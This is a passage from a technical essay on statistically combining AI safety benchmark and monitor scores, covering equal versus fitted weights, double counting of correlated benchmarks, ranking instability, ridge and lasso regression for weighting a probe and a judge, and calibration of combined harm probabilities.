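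The break-even point also depends on how different the best weights are and how much the signals overlap. For two signals with a correlation of *r*, let *d* be the difference between the true weights. Equal weights, with only their overall size fitted, add d²(1 − r)/2 to the squared prediction error. Fitting the second weight removes this error but adds σ²/n on average. Fitted weights therefore predict better when *d* exceeds the standard error of its estimate. In the earlier example of 100 transcripts, the difference must exceed 0.63 at a correlation of 0.95, but only 0.14 if the signals are uncorrelated. A compromise is to fit the weights and shrink them towards equality.

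Before using equal weights, the evaluator must know which direction of each score is better, put the scores on a common scale, and check that they correlate positively. Dawes calls equal weighting without standardization nonsensical, and Wainer would discard any signal whose direction is unclear. Some safety scores don't correlate positively even when their directions are right, such as scores for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones.

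However, positive correlations are not enough to make the average a good measure. Connolly considers two measures that correlate at 0.71. If they share only the quantity of interest, each correlates with it at 0.84, and their average does at 0.91. But if they share only an irrelevant influence, such as the method of measurement, the measures and their average may all be unrelated to the quantity of interest. Two benchmarks scored by the same language model could agree for either reason, and without a target, one could not tell which from the average.

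### Double counting

Suppose an evaluator averages three standardized benchmarks with equal weights. Two of them test refusal of harmful requests and have a correlation of 0.95. The third tests resistance to prompt injection and is uncorrelated with the others. The variance of the sum is the sum of all the entries in the correlation matrix, which is 3 + 2 × 0.95 = 4.9. The two refusal benchmarks account for 3.9 of this, or 80%, although they have only 67% of the weight, so the ranking mostly reflects refusal.

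Deriving the weights from the data with the first principal component makes this worse. It gives the two refusal benchmarks equal weights and the injection benchmark none. If the injection benchmark had a correlation of 0.1 with each of the others, it would receive about a fifth of the weight of either. Adding more near-copies of the refusal tests would reduce its weight further. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, object that weights chosen to maximize variance do not reflect the values the index is supposed to express. They note that a simpler method replaced this one in an economic index of product market regulation.

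Composite indicators, such as the United Nations' Human Development Index, combine several measures of a country or institution into one number. Their developers usually present the weights as showing how important each component is. Paruolo and colleagues instead measure a component's actual influence by how much the variance of the index would fall, on average, if that component were held fixed. When the relationship between the component and the index is linear, this equals their squared correlation.

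In the example, the squared correlation with the combined score is 0.78 for each refusal benchmark and 0.20 for the injection benchmark, so equal weights give each refusal benchmark nearly four times the influence of the injection benchmark. The two figures of 0.78 overlap almost entirely, because the result on one refusal benchmark nearly determines the result on the other. *Weights and importance in composite indicators* (Becker, Saisana and colleagues, 2017) separates the influence a component has on its own from the influence it owes to its correlations with other components. Only 0.02 of each refusal benchmark's 0.78 is its own, compared with all of the injection benchmark's 0.20.

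Another definition divides the variance of the index according to each component's covariance with it, which gives 40%, 40% and 20%. *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish* (2014) proves that a component's unique contribution is unambiguous only if the components are uncorrelated. A statement such as "this benchmark counts for a third of our safety score" therefore has no definite meaning when benchmarks are correlated, unless it refers only to the weight, which has a clear meaning as an exchange rate. With equal weights, a gain of one standard deviation on any benchmark makes up for a loss of one standard deviation on any other.

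An evaluator could search for weights that produce the intended influence, as Becker and colleagues do with a computer. In this example, all three benchmarks have the same squared correlation with the total if the injection benchmark gets 1.95 times the weight of each refusal benchmark, which gives weights of about 0.25, 0.25 and 0.49. But no positive weights would give the first refusal benchmark twice the influence of the second, because the ratio of their squared correlations with the total cannot exceed 1/0.95², or about 1.11. Paruolo and colleagues examined six indices, including two university rankings, and found that correlations often made it impossible to achieve the stated importance.

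### Four remedies and the judgements behind them

The evaluator can also change the structure of the score instead of searching for weights. The table shows what several methods do in the example.

| Method | Weight of first refusal benchmark | Weight of second refusal benchmark | Weight of injection benchmark | Share of variance from refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 80% |
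| First principal component | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 100% |
| Score on a single factor | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 100% |
| Average within groups first | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 49% |
| Drop the second refusal benchmark | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |

To average within groups, the evaluator averages the two refusal scores, then averages the result with the injection score. This keeps both refusal benchmarks, so their separate errors partly cancel out, and refusal no longer gets extra weight just because it has more tests. But it assumes that refusal and resistance to injection matter equally. Someone who thinks refusal is twice as important would do better with the original equal weights, which happen to count refusal twice.

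The evaluator must also decide how strongly benchmarks must correlate to be grouped together. Navasardyan and Davtyan merged the two pairs of robotics and spatial-reasoning benchmarks with correlations above 0.8, which reduced the 12 columns to ten. Under the new average, 22 of the 51 models moved three or more places in the ranking. GPT-4o rose nine places, and MiMo-Embodied-7B fell nine. A cut-off of 0.75 would also have merged ERQA and RealWorldQA, which correlate at 0.76. Navasardyan and Davtyan do not present the new ranking as the correct one, since merging pairs is itself a choice.

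Dropping one of the two refusal benchmarks saves the work of running it, and the resulting score correlates at 0.99 with the grouped score. This method also gives refusal and injection equal importance. However, it ignores anything that only the discarded benchmark measures. That may be reasonable at a correlation of 0.95, but Sha and Zhao caution that two tests can measure different abilities that current models happen to have together. If later models have one ability without the other, the evaluator will no longer have the test that could detect it.

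Factor scores estimate each model's value on the unobserved factor. In the example, the factor explains the correlation between the refusal benchmarks and is unrelated to the injection benchmark, which therefore gets no weight. The injection benchmark cannot form a second factor on its own, because a factor has to explain a correlation between at least two benchmarks. Using factor scores therefore assumes that only what benchmarks share is worth measuring. This is reasonable within the refusal pair, where both tests are supposed to reflect one tendency, but not for the whole score if resisting injected instructions matters in its own right. An analysis with several factors would produce several scores, and the evaluator would still have to choose how to weight them.

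The last option is to report a profile, in this case one number for refusal and one for resistance to injection. Becker and colleagues mention a sustainability index whose components correlated negatively, so analysts concluded that the components should be shown side by side instead of added up. A profile still requires some value judgements, because someone chooses which metrics appear in it, and a reader who has to pick one model must weigh them against one another.

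Dawes's evidence suggests that readers may do this badly. In all the datasets above, equal weights predicted the outcome better than human judges did. The correlation with the faculty ratings was 0.48 for equal weights and 0.19 for the admissions committee. Dawes argues that people are good at choosing what to measure and poor at combining the measurements. But those studies had an outcome to check against. When people disagree about how much refusal should count relative to resistance to injection, no outcome can show whose weights are better, and a profile at least leaves the disagreement visible.

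### How well one number can follow two scores

The cost of merging two scores depends on their correlation. Sha and Zhao prove that if two standardized scores have a correlation of ρ, no positively weighted sum of them can correlate with both at more than

√((1 + ρ)/2)

The result holds for any single score, however it is calculated. Let s₁, s₂ and *c* be standardized scores, where s₁ and s₂ are the two being combined and *c* is any other score. The correlations of *c* with s₁ and s₂ add up to its covariance with s₁ + s₂, which is at most the standard deviation of s₁ + s₂, or √(2 + 2ρ). The smaller of the two correlations is at most half their sum, so it is at most √(2 + 2ρ)/2 = √((1 + ρ)/2). The plain average of s₁ and s₂ reaches this limit, so for two scores, equal weights are the fairest compromise in the sense that they make the smaller correlation as large as possible.

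For the refusal benchmarks in the example, the limit is 0.99, so merging them loses almost no information. For a refusal score and the uncorrelated injection score, it is 0.71. The limit falls quickly when scores are negatively correlated. Sha and Zhao calculate a limit of 0.42 for MATH and MuSR among the 188 models where their correlation was −0.64. HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard correlate at roughly −0.7, so their limit would be about 0.39, and a reader would learn rather little about either from a combined score.

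The same expression shows how much the choice of weights can matter for two signals. A positive weighting agrees least with the plain average when it puts nearly all the weight on one signal, and its correlation with the average then approaches √((1 + ρ)/2). If the two refusal benchmarks correlate at 0.95, any positive weighting of them has a correlation of at least 0.987 with their plain average.

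### Why first place is unstable

*In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998) argues from Wilks's theorem that weights do not matter when people select from the top of a list, because changing them barely changes the order. Sha and Zhao's results provide a test of this claim on the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose six benchmarks all correlate positively across 4,576 models.

They drew 10,000 sets of random weights, with every combination of positive weights adding up to 1 equally likely. The model that leads under equal weights, which ranked only 441st on MATH, lost first place in 38% of the draws, and 23 models came first at least once. They then repeated the test with weights closer to or further from equality. The leader changed in 12% of draws when each weight was typically within about five percentage points of one sixth, and in 63% when one or two benchmarks usually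 dominated.

Removing a redundant benchmark can have a similar effect. Without MMLU-Pro, which nearly duplicates BBH, 97% of model pairs kept the same order, and nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten. But the leader dropped to fourth place, and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. The claim that weights do not matter therefore holds fairly well for drawing up a shortlist, but not for picking the top model.

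This is partly because a correlation is calculated over all the models, and most of them are nowhere near the top. If the scores from two weightings correlate at 0.99, a model's standardized score typically differs by about 0.14 standard deviations between them, and the gap between two models changes by about 0.20. That hardly matters when comparing a good model with a mediocre one. But if the scores of 4,576 models follow a normal distribution, the best model leads the second best by only about 0.25 standard deviations on average, and by less than 0.20 about half the time. Two weightings that correlate at 0.99 can therefore easily put the top two models in opposite orders.

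*Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* (McClelland, 1978) gives a further reason. A model that another model beats on every benchmark cannot come first under any positive weights, so the only contenders are the models that no other model beats on everything. With two benchmarks, whichever of two contenders scores higher on one must score lower on the other. The contenders' scores therefore correlate negatively, even if the scores of all models correlate positively, and Wilks's condition fails among the contenders.

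Suppose the right weights for two signals are 0.75 and 0.25, and an evaluator uses equal weights instead. If the signals correlate at 0.95, the equal-weight score explains 99% of the variance in the correctly weighted score. If they are uncorrelated, it explains 80%. McClelland considers contenders spread along a quarter circle, where each further gain on one attribute requires a larger loss on the other. The attributes then correlate at −0.93, and the equal-weight score explains only about 12% of the variance.

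An evaluator who uses equal weights may choose the wrong option but lose little value. On the quarter circle, equal weights give the highest score to the option that scores 0.71 on both attributes, although the best option scores 0.95 and 0.32. Under the correct weights, these options are worth 0.71 and 0.79, so the evaluator keeps 90% of the attainable value. In a real comparison of 24 cars on 11 attributes, the car ranked first by equal weights was worth 59 points under an automobile club's own weights, while the best car was worth 68.

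Dawes and McClelland draw different conclusions from the choice of ammunition for the Denver police in the 1970s. Policymakers could not agree on how to weigh stopping power against the risk of injury, so researchers weighted the criteria equally and found a bullet that was better on all of them than the one in use. Dawes presents this as a success. McClelland points out that the two criteria had a correlation of −0.98 and that only three of the 80 bullets could have ranked first, whatever the weights. If stopping power had deserved a weight of 0.7, equal weights would have achieved only 65% of the attainable value. The bullet chosen with equal weights was better than the old one, but using those weights also meant deciding the disputed tradeoff between stopping power and injury.

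McClelland's remedy is easier for people than setting exact weights, because they only rank the attributes by importance. The ranks then determine the weights, so with 11 attributes the most important gets 11, the next gets 10, and so on. In the car example, this selected the same car as the club's detailed weights. McClelland also recommends a check that an evaluator could apply to any safety score. The evaluator lists the weightings that reasonable people might defend, finds the winner under each, and calculates how much value would be lost under each by choosing the proposed winner instead. If the losses are all small, the exact weights are not worth arguing about.

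## Steadying fitted weights with ridge regression and its alternatives

When there is a target to fit, penalizing large weights can reduce the swings in weights that overlapping metrics cause. The best-known such method is ridge regression, which Hoerl and Kennard (1970) developed in *Ridge Regression* for industrial data in which correlated factors often gave least-squares weights that were far too large or had the wrong sign. Engineers could ignore the individual weights or drop some factors, but neither helped much if they wanted to use the fitted equation to control a process. An evaluator deciding which monitor to improve has a similar problem.

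### Adding a constant to the diagonal

Least squares minimizes the squared errors alone. Ridge regression adds a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, so for standardized signals it minimizes

(1/n)‖y − Xw‖² + α‖w‖²

where ‖·‖² means the sum of squares and α is the penalty strength. Setting the derivative to zero gives

ŵ = (C + αI)⁻¹r

Here C is the correlation matrix of the signals, I is the identity matrix, and r lists the covariance of each signal with the target. Ridge regression differs from least squares only in adding α to the diagonal of C. Along an eigenvector of C with eigenvalue λ, least squares divides the component of r by λ, and ridge regression divides it by λ + α. The component of the ridge weights in that direction is therefore λ/(λ + α) times its least-squares value.

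In the earlier example, a probe and a judge scored 100 transcripts with a correlation of 0.95. The shared direction (the sum of the two scores) had an eigenvalue of 1.95, and the difference had one of 0.05. With a ridge penalty of α = 0.1, the shared direction keeps 1.95/2.05 = 95% of its least-squares value, while the difference keeps 0.05/0.15 = 33%. The sampling variance along a direction with eigenvalue λ falls from σ²/(nλ) to σ²λ/(n(λ + α)²), and the standard error of each weight falls from 0.32 to 0.12. Reaching 0.12 with least squares would take about 760 transcripts.

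Ridge regression steadies the weights but also biases them. If both true weights are 0.3, the ridge weights average 0.285, a bias of only 0.015 each, and the share of samples with a negative weight drops from 35% to about 1%. But if the true weights are 0.6 and 0, the ridge weights average 0.39 and 0.19. The judge then gets about a third of the total weight, although it adds nothing to the probe.

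Ridge regression in effect assumes that similar signals deserve similar weights. Splitting a total weight of 0.6 evenly between two signals gives a sum of squares of 0.18, while putting it all on one gives 0.36. Because the two signals are nearly the same, both options fit the data about equally well, and the penalty pushes the weights towards the even split. The table shows this for several penalties when the true weights are 0.6 and 0.

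| Penalty | Shared direction keeps | Difference keeps | Standard error of each weight | Average weights | Added squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0.32 | 0.60 and 0.00 | 0.020 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 83% | 0.27 | 0.55 and 0.05 | 0.017 |
| 0.1 | 95% | 33% | 0.12 | 0.39 and 0.19 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 66% | 5% | 0.04 | 0.21 and 0.18 | 0.053 |

The errors in the last column are in addition to the noise variance of 1, so penalties from 0 to 0.1 all predict about equally well. But they give the judge quite different weights.

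Ridge regression also shrinks a group of near-duplicates less than a signal that stands alone. A third signal, uncorrelated with the other two, would have an eigenvalue of 1 and keep 91% of its weight at a penalty of 0.1, while the shared direction would keep 95%. At a penalty of 1, they would keep 50% and 66%. A behaviour measured by several similar benchmarks therefore has a small advantage over one measured by a single benchmark.

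### Why some bias is worth accepting

Hoerl and Kennard proved that some positive penalty always gives a lower expected total squared error in the weights than least squares. As the penalty rises from zero, the variance immediately falls at a rate proportional to the sum of 1/λ² over all directions. The squared bias starts out flat, because it grows with α² for small penalties. A small enough penalty therefore always reduces the variance by more than it increases the squared bias. In the example, 1/λ² is 400 for the difference and 0.26 for the shared direction, so nearly all the gain comes from the difference.

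The proof guarantees an improvement for penalties below σ²/(nθ²), where θ is the largest component of the true weights along any direction. In the example, this limit is 0.056 whether the true weights are 0.3 and 0.3 or 0.6 and 0. A penalty of 0.1 is above the limit but still helps, reducing the expected total squared error of the two weights from 0.205 to 0.027 in the first case and to 0.107 in the second. For true weights that sum to 0.6, this penalty does worse than least squares only when they differ by more than about 0.9.

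Since the limit depends on the true weights and the noise, the theorem shows that a good penalty exists but not how to find it. *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression* describes a stronger theorem from 1961, in which a shrinkage rule for estimating several normal means at once has a lower expected total squared error than the usual estimate, whatever the true means are. In regression, as Hoerl and Kennard describe it, this rule multiplies all the weights by the same constant. The ratio of the probe's weight to the judge's stays the same, so the rule would not help decide how to split the weight between them.

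Ridge regression can also be derived from a prior, a probability distribution that describes which weights are plausible before seeing the data. If each weight has an independent normal prior with mean zero and variance σ²/(nα), the ridge weights are the means of the weights' distribution after updating on the data. In the example, the prior variance is 0.1, so each weight has a 95% prior probability of lying between −0.62 and 0.62. The transcripts contain little information about the difference between the weights, so the estimated difference stays close to its prior mean of zero.

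Evaluators should not copy a penalty from one dataset to another, because the prior it implies narrows as the dataset grows. With a million labelled passages, a penalty of 0.1 would correspond to a prior standard deviation of 0.003, which is far too narrow. If the true weights were 0.6 and 0, the ridge weights would still average 0.39 and 0.19 and barely vary from sample to sample. Least squares would estimate each weight with a standard error of about 0.003. Keeping the same prior requires reducing α in proportion to 1/n.

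### Choosing the penalty

Hoerl and Kennard recommended choosing the penalty by eye from a ridge trace, a plot of every weight against the penalty. The analyst looks for a penalty at which the weights are stable and reasonable in size, weights that seemed to have the wrong sign have switched, and the squared error has not risen much. Hoerl and Kennard did not think this choice could be fully automated, because it depends on what the analyst knows about the process behind the data.

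The rule about signs is risky because a negative weight can be correct. In the earlier example, where the probe's correlation with the target was 0.50 and the judge's was 0.60, the best weights were −0.72 and 1.28. A penalty of 0.1 changes them to −0.07 and 0.60, and a penalty above 0.14 makes the probe's weight positive. An analyst who expected a positive sign would think the penalty was working. But at a penalty of 0.1, the explained variance has already fallen from 41% to 36.5%, barely more than the 36% the judge explains alone.

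Cross-validation is the usual automatic way to choose the penalty. The analyst divides the data into parts, fits the weights on all but one part, and measures the errors on the part left out. The analyst repeats this for every part and for a range of penalties, then keeps the penalty with the smallest error. However, a wide range of penalties predicts almost equally well. When the true weights are 0.6 and 0, a penalty of 0.1 reduces the expected squared prediction error by only 0.005 compared with no penalty. A comparison of the two fits on 100 transcripts would have a standard error of roughly 0.02, so the penalty with the smaller measured error could easily be the worse one.

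Automatic rules for choosing the penalty can also disagree widely on the same data. In *Anomalies in the Foundations of Ridge Regression*, Jensen and Ramirez (2008) applied five common rules to data on staff hours at 17 US naval hospitals, with five highly correlated signals. The penalties ranged from 0.0004 to 0.617, and even two versions of cross-validation gave 0.0048 and 0.23. Seventeen rows is a very small dataset, but some safety evaluations have no more.

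Šinkovec, Heinze and colleagues (2021) show in *To tune or not to tune* that cross-validation can work very badly when positives are rare. They constructed two datasets of 100 cases with one yes-or-no signal. In the first, the signal was present in 80 cases, nine of them positive, and absent in 20 cases, all negative. Cross-validation chose the smallest available penalty, 0.000001, and the fit did not produce a meaningful weight. In the second dataset, one of the 20 cases without the signal was positive. Cross-validation then chose the largest available penalty, 100, and the weight was only 0.06, compared with 0.65 under a moderate penalty fixed in advance.

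Changing a single label moved the amount of shrinkage chosen by cross-validation from one extreme to the other. In the first dataset, an unpenalized fit correctly gives the cases without the signal a probability of zero, and any penalty makes those predictions worse. The second dataset has one positive case without the signal. When cross-validation leaves that case out, the unpenalized fit gives it a probability of zero. This is a huge error, so cross-validation favours as much shrinkage as possible.

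Šinkovec and colleagues then simulated 72 scenarios, each with 1,000 datasets of 100 to 500 cases, with 10% or 25% of cases positive. Because they knew the true weights, they could calculate the best penalty for each dataset. The penalties chosen from the data varied widely, and their correlation with the best ones was mostly negative. When chance makes a signal look stronger than it is, a large weight also predicts well in cross-validation, so cross-validation leads to little shrinkage when more is needed.

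They recommend fixing the penalty in advance from a plausible range for the odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of a positive outcome are multiplied when a signal rises by one standard deviation. A 95% range of 0.25 to 4 corresponds to a normal prior with variance 0.5 on the log-odds weight, and a range of 1/16 to 16 to a variance of 2. With the narrower range, the error in the weight they tracked was clearly smaller than with penalties chosen from the data. Predictions were also better when the true effects were strong and every signal was relevant. Irrelevant signals made the fixed penalties perform worse, and cross-validation then usually predicted better. The narrower range's advantage may be partly luck, since its penalty was typically close to the best one for estimating that weight.

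The simulated signals came from variables with correlations of at most 0.5, so they don't test near-duplicates directly. The earlier formula for logistic regression gives a rough estimate of how a fixed prior would affect near-duplicates. With the 26 self-harm violations that Williams and colleagues found in GPT-5.4 responses, and two weak monitors with a correlation of 0.95, the narrower range would reduce each weight's standard error from 0.63 to about 0.26.

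But a range that suits medical risk factors may be too narrow for good monitors. Suppose a monitor's scores are normally distributed with the same spread for harmful and harmless transcripts, and harmful ones score three standard deviations higher on average. The right log-odds weight is then 3, an odds ratio of about 20, which is outside both ranges. Evaluators could instead base the range on the weights that similar monitors received in earlier, larger datasets.

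Šinkovec and colleagues also tested Firth's correction, a mild penalty with no strength to tune. It performed well in most scenarios and gives finite weights even when the signals separate positives from negatives perfectly. However, linear transformations of the signals, such as replacing two scores with their sum and difference, do not affect it. It therefore does not shrink the weight on the difference between two near-copies more than the weight on their sum, and it helps more with rare positives than with overlapping signals.

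### Interpreting ridge weights

Sharma and colleagues applied ridge regression to samples with ten rows per feature from their superconductor and glass data. Penalties of 0.01 to 0.1 gave slightly better predictions on held-out data than no penalty, and much larger ones gave worse predictions. At a penalty of 0.1, the weights varied far less between bootstrap samples, and near-duplicate features seldom had strongly opposite weights. Because ridge weights look more reasonable than least-squares weights, readers may mistake them for measures of importance.

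However, changing the penalty affected the weights far more than the predictions. Sharma and colleagues plot the weights only for penalties of 0 and 0.1, but cite earlier work in which the weights changed drastically while predictive performance stayed essentially the same. They conclude that good predictions cannot be used to choose the right penalty for interpreting the weights. As the penalty grows, the ridge weights become proportional to each signal's correlation with the target, so their signs may look sensible only because the method has stopped adjusting for overlap between signals.

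Sharma and colleagues offer a guideline for the size of the penalty. They define a signal's VIF under ridge regression as the average of λ/(λ + α)² over the directions, weighted by the signal's share in each. This expression is largest when λ = α, so no VIF can exceed 1/(4α), and a penalty of 0.025 is always enough to bring the VIFs down to the conventional cut-off of 10. In the example with a penalty of 0.1, the limit is 2.5 and the actual VIF is 1.3. But this VIF measures only variance, so it would be 1.3 whether the true weights were 0.3 and 0.3 or 0.6 and 0, although the bias is much larger in the second case.

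Bias also makes the usual confidence intervals unreliable. If the true weights are 0.6 and 0, an interval of 1.96 standard errors around each ridge weight would contain the true value in only 54% of samples for the probe and 64% for the judge, instead of 95%. *The Raise Regression* (Salmerón Gómez, García García and García Pérez, 2021) reviews decades of work on this problem. One of the main results, from 1977, is that exact tests give the same t-statistics as least squares when the penalty is fixed in advance. Shrinkage therefore cannot make an inconclusive test of one monitor's weight conclusive.

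Their own alternative, raise regression, enlarges the part of one signal that the others cannot predict. The analyst fits that signal to the others, multiplies the remainder by some factor, adds it back to the signal, and runs least squares. This lowers the correlation between the signals without changing the predictions or the usual tests of overall fit, but it changes what the weights mean. As the analyst raises the judge's score further, the probe's weight approaches the value it would have without the judge in the equation. The method provides no new evidence about how to divide the weight between the probe and the judge.

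Jensen and Ramirez criticised the theory behind ridge regression. Hoerl and Kennard had also presented the ridge weights as those with the smallest squared error among all weights with a given sum of squares. Jensen and Ramirez objected that fixing this sum in advance would require a different penalty for each sample. The resulting weights would not have the bias and variance that Hoerl and Kennard derived, because those formulas apply to a fixed penalty. Jensen and Ramirez also found two anomalies in the hospital data. As the penalty increased, the overall size of the weights fell and then rose again, and so did the largest VIF.

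Kapat and Goel (2010) responded in an article also called *Anomalies in the Foundations of Ridge Regression*. They showed that the size of the weights always falls as the penalty grows if both are kept on the same scale. They traced the first anomaly to the original analysis having fitted the weights to standardized signals but measured their size after converting them back to the original units. In their rejoinder, *Anomalies in Ridge Regression*, Jensen and Ramirez (2010) mostly conceded the corrections, but pointed out that analysts routinely convert the weights back and maintained that ridge regression in practice does not rest on constrained optimization.

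A simpler explanation for the rise in the VIFs is that Jensen and Ramirez's VIF for ridge regression depends on how strongly the errors in the weights correlate, not on how large those errors are. In the probe and judge example, that correlation is −0.95 without a penalty, zero at a penalty of about 0.31, and close to +0.95 at very large penalties. As the penalty grows, their VIF would therefore fall from 10.3 to 1 and then climb back towards 10.3, while the standard errors of the weights fell throughout.

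Jensen and Ramirez's objection to the theory has little effect on the calculations above, which use a fixed penalty and can be justified by a prior. They accept that ridge regression is useful, but suggest justifying it as a way to make the equations less sensitive to small changes in the data. Their objection matters more when an evaluator chooses the penalty from the same data, because the penalty then varies from sample to sample and a standard error such as 0.12 leaves out that variation.

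### The lasso and other alternatives

Other methods make different assumptions from ridge regression. The table shows their results on the same two signals, with all penalties set to 0.1. The first column of results assumes 100 transcripts and true weights of 0.3 each. The other two columns show what the methods would give with unlimited data and the same penalty.

| Method | Samples with a zero or negative weight | Weights if the true ones are 0.6 and 0 | Variance explained if the best weights are −0.72 and 1.28 |
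|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 35% | 0.60 and 0.00 | 41.0% |
| Ridge regression | 1% | 0.39 and 0.19 | 36.5% |
| Lasso | 44% | 0.50 and 0.00 | 35.0% |
| Elastic net | 4% | 0.34 and 0.14 | 33.9% |
| Principal components regression | 0% | 0.30 and 0.30 | 31.0% |
| Non-negative least squares | 35% | 0.60 and 0.00 | 36.0% |
| Shrinking towards equal weights | 1% | 0.40 and 0.20 | 36.6% |

The lasso penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the weights instead of the sum of their squares. The lasso fit in the table minimizes half the mean squared error plus 0.1 times that sum. The lasso sets some weights to exactly zero, which helps an evaluator who wants to run fewer monitors, and it suits cases where only a few signals matter.

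With near-duplicates, however, the lasso's choice of which signal to drop is close to random. Weights of 0.3 and 0.3 have the same absolute sum as weights of 0.6 and 0, so the penalty does not favour an even split. As long as both weights are positive, the lasso reduces their sum but leaves their difference at its least-squares value, and overlap makes that difference unstable. In the example, the lasso drops one of two equally useful monitors in 44% of samples, and is equally likely to drop the probe or the judge. If the true weights are 0.6 for the probe and 0 for the judge, it keeps only the probe in 56% of samples, both in 39%, and only the judge in 4%. An evaluator should therefore not treat a zero weight from one sample as evidence that a monitor is useless.

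The elastic net combines the lasso and ridge penalties. The ridge part shrinks the difference between the weights of near-duplicate signals, so they tend to stay in or drop out together, while the lasso part can still remove irrelevant signals. In the example, the elastic net drops one monitor in only 4% of samples. It is a reasonable choice when there are many signals, some irrelevant and others nearly the same. But it requires choosing two penalty strengths, which is hard with few positives, and it shrinks the weights twice. Šinkovec and colleagues suspect that any method that uses the data to choose its penalty will have the same small-sample problem they found with ridge regression.

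Principal components regression fits the target to the directions with the largest eigenvalues and ignores the others. Keeping only the shared direction gives the probe and the judge equal weights in every sample, with a standard error of 0.05. The method assumes that directions in which the signals vary little are irrelevant to the target. If that is wrong, it can do worse than a single signal. In the example with the correct negative weight, it explains 31% of the variance, while the judge alone explains 36%. Ridge regression makes a milder version of the same assumption, since it shrinks the weights on these directions without removing them. Zou's *Comment* discusses a version of principal components regression that is partly guided by the target.

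Requiring non-negative weights is appropriate if no signal should lower the score, and it needs no penalty. It also prevents an attacker from lowering the combined score by raising the probe's harmfulness score, which would work if the probe had a negative weight. But the restriction does little to stabilize the weights. Whenever least squares gives one of two equally useful monitors a negative weight, the restricted fit sets that weight to zero and relies entirely on the other. The restriction also removes negative weights that correctly cancel noise.

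Finally, an evaluator can shrink the weights towards their average instead of towards zero, by penalizing the squared difference between each weight and the average. This doesn't reduce the overall strength of the score. The result is almost the same as ridge regression for two near-duplicates, but differs more for unrelated signals, whose weights are pulled towards one another. The method assumes that the signals are about equally informative and point in the same direction, so it would raise the weight of a useless monitor. If only some benchmarks are near-duplicates, the evaluator can apply the penalty within each group of duplicates, so that the other benchmarks' weights aren't pulled towards an average.

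Ridge regression or shrinkage towards equal weights seems safest for two or three monitors when there is good reason to think they are similarly useful. None of the penalized methods in the table handles every case well, because each relies on its own assumption about how to divide weight between near-duplicates.

### Priors in a small group of models

The same problem arises within benchmarks. In the item response model of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, an item's discrimination acts as its weight. Discriminations are hard to estimate with at most 192 models and hundreds of items per benchmark. If an item perfectly separates the stronger models from the weaker ones, its estimated discrimination grows without limit, much like the weights in a logistic regression that perfectly separates positives from negatives.

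Fonseca Rivera and colleagues added a log-normal prior on discrimination and a normal prior on each item's intercept. To test the priors, they randomly split the models in half, fitted each half separately, and selected the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. Without priors, these items kept 28% of their discrimination in the second half on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, averaged over ten random splits. With priors, they kept 68% and 76%, and most of the other estimates hardly changed.

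The low figures without priors are a selection effect. The items with the highest estimates rank there partly because of chance in the first half, which does not carry over to the second. Evaluators who build a shorter test from the top items would therefore choose many of them by chance. Priors made the estimates more repeatable, but not necessarily more accurate. A prior strong enough to give every item the same discrimination would score 100% on this repeatability check without showing which items are best. The shorter tests that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built with the priors are better evidence. For each of the three factors, 25 selected items estimated the abilities of new models more accurately than 25 random items did, although the difference was tiny for contextual harm.

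### Checking and reporting the weights

Before interpreting fitted weights, an evaluator can resample the data, keeping related rows together, and repeat the whole fit, including the choice of penalty. In the probe and judge example, this would show that the data support only the sum of the least-squares weights.

Resampling does not reveal bias, though. If the true weights are 0.6 and 0, ridge regression with a penalty of 0.1 gives weights near 0.39 and 0.19 in sample after sample, and an evaluator could mistake this consistency for accuracy. Refitting with several penalties is a partial check. If the judge's weight rises from about 0 to 0.19 as the penalty goes from 0 to 0.1 and the predictions remain equally good, the choice of penalty determines the judge's weight.

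It also helps to refit the score without each signal in turn and measure the errors on held-out data. Near-duplicates have to be removed together as well as one at a time. With true weights of 0.3 each and unlimited data, removing either monitor and refitting raises the mean squared error by only 0.009, because the other can take over, while removing both raises it by 0.351.

When individual weights fail these checks, the evaluator can report one weight for the group. For standardized signals, the sum of the probe's and the judge's weights is the expected rise in severity when both scores go up by one standard deviation. With 100 transcripts, least squares might give an estimate of 0.6 for this sum, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 0.8. The evaluator could then report that the two monitors together are clearly informative, but that the data do not show how much each contributes. Fonseca Rivera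 and colleagues ask evaluators to justify the weights in any combined safety score. If a penalty determined how the weight was divided between two monitors, that justification should include the penalty and the reason for choosing it.

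## Keeping the combined probability calibrated

Weights can be stable from sample to sample and still produce wrong probabilities. Three errors are common. Treating overlapping signals as independent counts the same evidence more than once, which makes the probabilities too extreme. Fitting weights to few cases without a penalty also makes the probabilities too extreme. A heavy penalty instead pulls predictions towards the base rate (the overall share of positive cases), so the score understates the highest risks.

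### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose 1% of transcripts are harmful, and each of two monitors flags 80% of the harmful ones and 4% of the harmless ones. A flag is 20 times as likely on a harmful transcript as on a harmless one, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of harm by this likelihood ratio. The odds start at 1 to 99. If the monitors' mistakes are unrelated, two flags raise the odds to 400 to 99, a probability of 80%. If the second monitor only repeats the first, its flag adds no information, so the odds are 20 to 99 and the probability is 17%.

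Most pairs of monitors fall between independence and exact duplication. Suppose that when the first monitor flags a transcript, the second also flags it in 90% of harmful cases and 50% of harmless ones. The second flag then multiplies the odds of harm by 1.8, rather than by 20 as it would under independence, and the probability of harm is 27%. Assuming independence can also understate the risk when neither monitor flags a transcript. It gives a risk of 0.04%, but if the second monitor is a copy of the first, the risk is 0.2%.

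Naive Bayes multiplies likelihood ratios as if all signals were independent. *Bayes and Naive Bayes Classifier* (2014) notes that it still picks the right class whenever that class gets the higher probability, even if the probability is grossly inaccurate. In the example with a copied monitor, it picks the wrong class because 80% and 17% are on opposite sides of 50%.

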